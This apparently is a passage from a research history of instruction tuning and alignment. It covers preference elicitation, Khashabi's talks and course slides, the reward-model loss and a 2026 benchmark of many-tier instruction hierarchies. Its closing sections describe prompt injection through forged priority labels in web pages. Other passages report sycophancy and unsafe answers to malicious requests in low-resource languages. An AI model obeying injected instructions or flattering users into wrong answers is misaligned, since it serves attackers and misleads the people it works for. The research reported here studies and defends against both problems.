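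Questioning produced better predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in every setting, although the study had too few participants to establish this for the moral question. Participants generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a description. The clearest sign of why descriptions fail came from the email task, where one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Predictions in that task were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information.

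In Tamkin's study, the problem is that the user's instruction doesn't fully describe what they want. In the hidden-context paper, the instruction may be clear, but training has already taught the model to favour what most annotators liked. A clear instruction can also conflict with other people's safety, as in the prompts designed to produce harmful answers.

Instruction following has a good defense. A student who types "I can't afford college, what help is there?" supplies the fact that was missing from the reward model's data, and a model that follows instructions well should then mention the grant. Users can also correct a poor answer in their next message. The interviews in Tamkin's study also relied on instruction following. The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 to ask questions, and it then used the answers as a description of the task. For a simple request, such as correcting the spelling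 in a letter, several minutes of questions would waste time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be harmful, because it could serve the people with the most extreme ones. A developer therefore can't simply replace the majority's choice with the option with the highest average value.

The reply works only if users know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant and assumes that college is out of reach may never raise the subject of money. To help that student, the model has to follow instructions, but also offer information or ask the right question. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that Tamkin co-wrote, Handa, Gal and colleagues reported that language models struggled to ask informative questions and to judge how uncertain they were. Their system used a statistical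 method to choose each question and the language model to word it. The models in both studies are old by now, and current ones may well be better at asking questions.

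## What has Khashabi done through tutorials, talks and courses?

Khashabi has taught instruction tuning in a course at Johns Hopkins, shared his slides online and spoken about the subject elsewhere, but he doesn't appear to have given a conference tutorial on it. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of natural language processing research, publishes the abstracts of tutorials at the field's main conferences. His page there lists several dozen papers and a 2019 volume of student research that he co-edited, but no tutorial. He could have given one at NeurIPS or a summer school, which the archive doesn't cover.

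### How the tutorials changed between 2023 and 2025

Other researchers gave tutorials on instruction following in 2023 and 2025 at EMNLP, a large annual conference on natural language processing. Qinyuan Ye, one of Khashabi's fellow organisers, helped present the 2023 tutorial. The *Proceedings of the 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2023) lists it in the programme for 6 December, nine days before the workshop.

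In *LLM-driven Instruction Following*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) posed five questions: what an instruction is, how to build datasets and evaluate systems, how to present instructions to a model, when and why some instructions work better than others, and what concerns remain. The first question needed attention because researchers used "instruction" to mean quite different things. Some used it for prompts written to suit the way a pretrained model continues text. Others used it for classification tasks recast as questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which let them use existing training data for that problem. Yin and colleagues contrasted both with instructions that explain a task in ordinary language, as in Natural Instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions.

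The presenters cited Khashabi's work on how models respond to instructions written for people. In *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (2022), he, Mishra and three others rewrote instructions, for example by splitting a complex task into simpler ones or turning a paragraph into a list of steps. On 12 tasks, the new wording raised the average performance of GPT-3 models by 12.5% when the prompt also included examples, so some apparent failures to follow instructions were partly due to wording.

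The 2023 presenters set aside half an hour for concerns, including attacks that use instructions and the large number of training tasks that models needed. They also planned to mention scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, but they had only ten minutes for all future directions. The workshop's call for papers had left out scalable oversight.

Two years later, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning*, asked what researchers were focusing on, which training practices worked best and what new challenges had emerged. Wenpeng Yin was the only presenter to return from 2023. In asking these questions, the presenters took for granted that instruction tuning was a standard part of building a model, so they no longer had to explain why it was worth studying. They planned to cover training in stages,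 with instruction tuning followed by preference optimisation (training on comparisons between responses) and reinforcement learning.

The published abstract also listed training AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, as a topic. *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the tutorial's website, lists interpreting models' behaviour instead. The schedule has a half-hour session on explaining why models follow instructions and none on agents, although the presenters may have discussed agents elsewhere.

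### What Khashabi argued in Maryland

Khashabi's April 2023 talk at the University of Maryland, *Ailments of Alignment*, is the clearest statement of his own views from the months before the workshop. In the abstract, Khashabi (2023) described "an extraordinary arms race" to build larger and more powerful chatbots. He used "aligned", in quotation marks, for chatbots adapted to follow human demands "by producing appropriate responses".

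This is close to instruction following. Many AI safety researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want, including when nobody is giving it orders or checking its work. A chatbot that obeyed every harmful request would literally meet human demands but wouldn't be aligned in this broader sense. The word "appropriate" leaves room for refusals, but Khashabi didn't explain in the abstract who should decide what is appropriate.

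Khashabi went further than the workshop's joint rationale when he argued for academic research, saying that competition leads to opaque designs and that opacity leads to faulty models. The link between opacity and faults is the weakest step in his argument, because a company can find and fix many problems in private and has far more information than a university about how people use its chatbot. Opacity more obviously makes it harder for outsiders to work out why a fault occurs.

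Khashabi had made that stronger argument six months earlier, in October 2022, when he complained on X that more and more papers relied on new GPT-3 models whose training researchers knew little about. He asked how anyone could do science on "these murky foundations". The problem is especially serious for cross-task generalisation, because a researcher who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether a test task is new to it.

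Such models were hard to avoid, though. Self-Instruct, which Khashabi co-wrote two months later, used GPT-3 to generate its data and compared its results with InstructGPT's. His complaint is still reasonable, but disclosure by companies would have helped his own research too.

He wasn't opposed to the companies' progress, and in the abstract he called it exciting to see how far larger models could go. In March 2023 he dismissed a remark he had overheard that GPT-4 was the end of research on language and computer vision, which he thought as absurd as saying that the first iPhone had ended phone technology.

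Khashabi planned to discuss the size and diversity of human feedback and the choice of training algorithm, and to share partial results. The workshop's list of topics also included feedback and training methods, but this doesn't show that he wrote it, because many researchers were interested in both.

Two of his later papers give specific examples of what can go wrong. In one of them, *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues, with Khashabi as last author, found that models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious request was in a language with little available training text. Further training in those languages barely helped, so the researchers suspected that the problem began in pretraining. If so, more feedback would not be enough to fix it.

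Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Models accepted a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they judged both arguments side by side. Casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique, even if the user gave no reasons. This is a problem for any definition of alignment based on meeting demands, because a model may meet a user's demand by accepting a wrong answer.

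### The Johns Hopkins course and its slides

Khashabi's first course at Johns Hopkins, in autumn 2022, covered recent research papers on self-supervised models, which learn from raw data without labels written by people. A pretrained language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in a document, and the document supplies the correct answer. In spring 2023 he taught his first course on these models for undergraduates and master's students. He called the subject "a must-know for CS undergrads entering the job market" and put the slides and assignments online.

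The spring course covered instruction tuning and RLHF. On 4 April 2023, Khashabi shared a slide deck on both methods and asked for feedback. He was replying to a February post by Jesse Mu, who had helped make new slides for a Stanford course because few university lectures covered these subjects. Khashabi wrote that "we've updated this slide deck", so he had probably built on the Stanford slides. He posted a PDF and a PowerPoint version, which other teachers could easily adapt.

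A year later, Yizhong Wang, who had given a guest lecture in the course, credited Khashabi, Mu and Nathan Lambert on the title slide of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions*, a lecture of 12 April 2024, misspelling Khashabi's name (Wang, 2024). Wang also credited Mu or Lambert on several individual slides, but not Khashabi, so his contribution is hard to identify. One slide, on how to make language models "aligned with our intents that are articulated in language", resembles Khashabi's Maryland abstract and may be his.

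The lecture explains well why developers go beyond instruction tuning. Suppose someone asks for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. There is no single right answer, but instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce one story and penalises any departure from it, even by a word. A reward model avoids this problem because it can give high scores to many stories.

Wang also showed how to train the reward model. Let *R(s; p)* be its score for response *s* to prompt *p*. When a person prefers response *s_w* to response *s_l*, training tries to make this quantity small:

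*−log σ(R(s_w; p) − R(s_l; p))*

The function *σ* turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer *s_w*. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. At the workshop, Siththaranjan and colleagues had criticised this kind of single score for hiding disagreements between people.

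Wang ended with a list of open research questions:

- How is the diversity of training data related to its quality?
- How far can a model generalise, and where does this stop?
- Is reinforcement learning necessary, or could better supervised methods replace it?
- Does human feedback matter more than reinforcement learning?
- What is the best form of human feedback?
- With ever more data from people's interactions with models, could later training come to outweigh pretraining?

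These are Wang's questions, although Khashabi had also planned to discuss feedback and algorithms in Maryland. The question about diversity and quality follows from Self-Instruct, where varied instructions improved a model even though many of the answers were wrong.

### When instructions conflict

The 2021 definition of cross-task generalisation gave the model one instruction per task, so instructions could not conflict. An AI agent may receive instructions from its developer, its user, a web page and other agents at the same time. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow the right ones when they conflict. Jingyu Zhang is the first of six authors, all at Johns Hopkins, and Khashabi is the last.

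Developers already train models to rank instructions by source. Typically, the developer's standing instructions override the user's, which override text from a tool such as a search engine. This helps protect against prompt injection, since an instruction hidden in a web page should never override the user's. But current systems have only a few fixed ranks. In a group chat, for example, administrators, moderators and ordinary members may all count as "users", even if administrators should have the final word.

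Zhang and colleagues proposed attaching a priority to each instruction when the model is in use. If *I₁* to *I_N* are the instructions and *v₁* to *v_N* their priorities, the model receives

*R + f(I₁, v₁) + … + f(I_N, v_N)*

where *R* is now a general rule for settling conflicts, *f* adds a label with the priority, and the plus signs mean joining pieces of text. In one version, the labels are ranks and the lowest number wins. The other uses scores and the highest number wins, which makes it easier to insert a new priority between two old ones.

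The test has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model must write a short Python program while following 12 instructions about style. One might call for tabs, another for two spaces and another for four. The model should follow the one with the highest priority, and the program must also work. The other 426 tasks come from 46 real-world agents and average 12.8 instructions to follow and 6.6 to ignore. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked the conflicting instructions for these tasks, and people evaluated the results.

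The table shows the percentage of all tasks that some of the models passed.

| Model | Ranks (lowest wins) | Scores (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 28.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 26.6 |

The results look worse than they are because a model fails a task if it misses any instruction it should have followed. A model that followed each of 12.8 instructions 93% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of such tasks. Still, Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks that a score of at least about 80% is possible. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

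Zhang and colleagues argue that handling many ranks is a different skill from handling two. They cite OpenAI's reported scores of above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks, such as whether a user can extract the developer's hidden instructions, while the later GPT-5.4 passed only 39.4% of the new tasks. The strict marking and the number of instructions must explain part of this gap.

A more careful experiment compared three sets of coding tasks with the same number of winning style instructions. The easiest set had six ranks and no conflicts, and the hardest had 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts. Every model did worse on the hardest set, by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that conflicts make the tasks harder, but the total number of instructions also rose, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra ranks.

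More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting. The wording of the priorities also affected results, though it shouldn't have. Expressing priorities as scores instead of ranks lowered the coding results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points. When the researchers changed the priority scores by up to three while keeping their order, GPT-5.4's result changed from pass to fail or the reverse on 16.4% of the coding tasks. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but a developer would want a model to give an instruction the same priority whether its score is 82 or 84.

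The test assumes that someone trustworthy has already set the priorities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could base them on a sender's role or a publisher's reputation, but leave the choice for later research. A model could therefore pass every task and still serve a developer at a user's expense if the developer had ranked the instructions that way. It might also follow a clear instruction that doesn't express what the user wants, the problem Tamkin raised at the workshop.

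The researchers also acknowledge a security problem. The labels are ordinary text, so an attacker could put a top-priority label on a malicious instruction in a web page. Software could remove such labels before the page reaches the model, but the test contains no attacks, so it doesn't measure how well this would work.
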